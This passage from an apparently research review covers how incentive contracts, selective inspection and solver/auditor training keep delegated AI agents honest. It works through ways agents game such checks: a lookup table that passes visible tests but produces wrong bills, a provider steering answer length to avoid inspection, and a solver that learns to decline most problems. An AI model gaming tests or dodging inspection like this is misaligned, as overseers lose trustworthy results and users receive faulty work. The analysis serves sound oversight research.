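Opus did equally well after CREDIT. Smaller models improved less because they often failed to pass on the information or to use it. For example, OLMo-7B checked 99% of the time under the original pattern, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% of games. After GEPA, its teams succeeded in 2.9%.

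CREDIT got the models checking again, but it didn't teach them when a check was worthwhile. When the pattern was reversed, Opus still checked every time, even though none of its checks improved on the best alternative. The method also requires a developer to be able to identify the hidden fact and build matching versions around it. For the billing program, these could be jobs with identical visible tests but different hidden amounts and exchange rates. C's table would fail on most of them, while a real conversion that looked up the rate would work on all of them.

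### Contracts that pay for inspection only sometimes

Good measurement can cost more than it saves. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1, leaving a gain of 1 to share. If the user can't tell good work from bad without an inspection that also costs 1, the inspection uses up the whole gain.

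Their solution is to check a low-cost signal first and inspect only when that signal makes an inspection worthwhile. The contract specifies in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case. They tested this on existing benchmark data, with a provider secretly choosing among three OpenAI models to answer questions. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison of that answer with one from GPT-4.

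Under the best contract, the user inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that beat GPT-4's. The user pays $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. Assuming each winning answer is worth $2, the user gains $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

The calculation treats answer length as a fixed property of the model. A real provider could ask any model for shorter or longer answers and so decide which ones the user inspects. Answer length would then become another proxy score for the provider to game, and the contract would need recalculating.

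In a second case, about software repair, the user runs two tests and can pay for eight more. If tests are inexpensive, the best policy is to run the extra ones when both initial tests pass. As the price rises, it becomes better to run them when both fail, and eventually not to run them at all. An orchestrator worried about C would want the first policy, since a lookup table passes the initial tests. If C had read only those two tests, an orchestrator using the second policy would pay C without running the other eight.

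In theory, a user who inspects work at random can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more for work that passes. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and the user inspects everything, paying 1 for work that passes. If the user instead inspects 1% of the work and pays 100 each time inspected work passes, the provider's expected payment is the same, but the average cost of inspection falls from 1 to 0.01. Because the user can always repeat this step, no best contract exists, and the payments soon become absurdly large.

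Saig and colleagues show that a best contract exists again if either of two conditions is added. In the first, the user cannot commit to an inspection rate, so any announced rate must be one the user would actually want to follow. In the second, the contract cannot pay more after an inspection than without one. An orchestrator that spot-checks code and deducts money for faults already meets the second condition.

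Finding the best contract can also be computationally intractable. Saig and colleagues prove that it becomes feasible when the provider has only a few models to choose from, or when the two evaluations are independent and the user wants the most expensive model. The earlier measurements of judges' shared errors suggest that independence is hard to achieve if both evaluators are LLMs.

### Paying the verifier as well

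An auditor that rarely finds anything has little reason to keep looking. Agarwal and colleagues model this as a game between a solver, which does the work, and an auditor, which decides whether to check it. The solver is tempted to cheat by an amount T, and S is the difference between its rewards for honest work and for cheating that the auditor catches. The auditor earns R for catching a cheat, pays a for each audit and loses F for a false alarm. The game balances when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

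honest work = (R − a)/(R + F)

audit rate = T/S

With R = 1, a = 0.2 and F = 0.5, the solver works honestly 53% of the time. If T = 0.5 and S = 2, the auditor checks 25% of the work. Doubling S, for instance through a harsher penalty, lowers the audit rate to 12.5% but doesn't change the rate of honest work. Doubling R, the auditor's reward for a catch, raises the rate of honest work to 72%.

This conclusion differs from that of the deterrence inequality, which treats the chance of detection as fixed. Which one applies depends on the auditor. A program that checks every submission keeps doing so when cheating becomes rare, but a model trained with a penalty for each audit might learn to stop auditing. Agarwal and colleagues also note that gradual training may never settle at this balance, so they adjust the rewards during training.

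The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as a solver and one as an auditor. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a fault or let the code pass. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good outcomes. It scored a correct solution that the auditor let pass at 1.0, a fault the auditor caught at 0.5, an admission of failure at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected fault at −1.0.

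The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards it stayed near 60%, with or without an auditor. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under one of the fixed schemes. However, the solver declined to answer so often there that it solved fewer problems than under that scheme, and its overall value was lower than before training.

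The gain therefore came partly from attempting less. In another run, a solver trained alone with a reward for declining gave up on nearly everything, which is the danger of rewarding admitted failure. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could also be luck.

### Which schemes have faced a worker that can fake results

In most of these studies, the worker could do less or worse work but could not make bad work score well. The table lists what the worker could do in each study.

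| Scheme | What responded to the payment | Could it raise its score without the intended work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of quality (Sreenivas and Larson) | A learning algorithm, and three LLMs in a smaller test | No, because the researchers had the correct answers |
| Selective inspection (Saig and colleagues) | A hypothetical provider choosing a model | No, it could only choose a cheaper model |
| Stated share of team success (Malenfant) | Five LLMs with a scripted partner | No, success required a check |
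| Team score with optimised prompts (Malenfant) | LLMs rewriting their own instructions | Yes, by predicting the unsafe option from a visible pattern |
| Adaptive rewards (Agarwal and colleagues) | A solver and an auditor in training | Not by design, because separate tests decided whether the code was correct |

Research on token pricing considers dishonest providers, but they falsify their own bills rather than the work. Malenfant's optimised prompts are the closest to C's situation, because the ordinary team score rewarded the shortcut until CREDIT changed what earned credit. But that shortcut gave correct answers as long as the pattern held, whereas C's table produces wrong bills from the start.

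Outside these studies, Park's coursework project used a monitor that workers could fool, but it compared ways of dividing the reward and did not vary the size of a worker's share. The prediction that workers start faking once αg exceeds c is therefore still untested, as is the possibility that a higher share combined with hidden tests would discourage faking.
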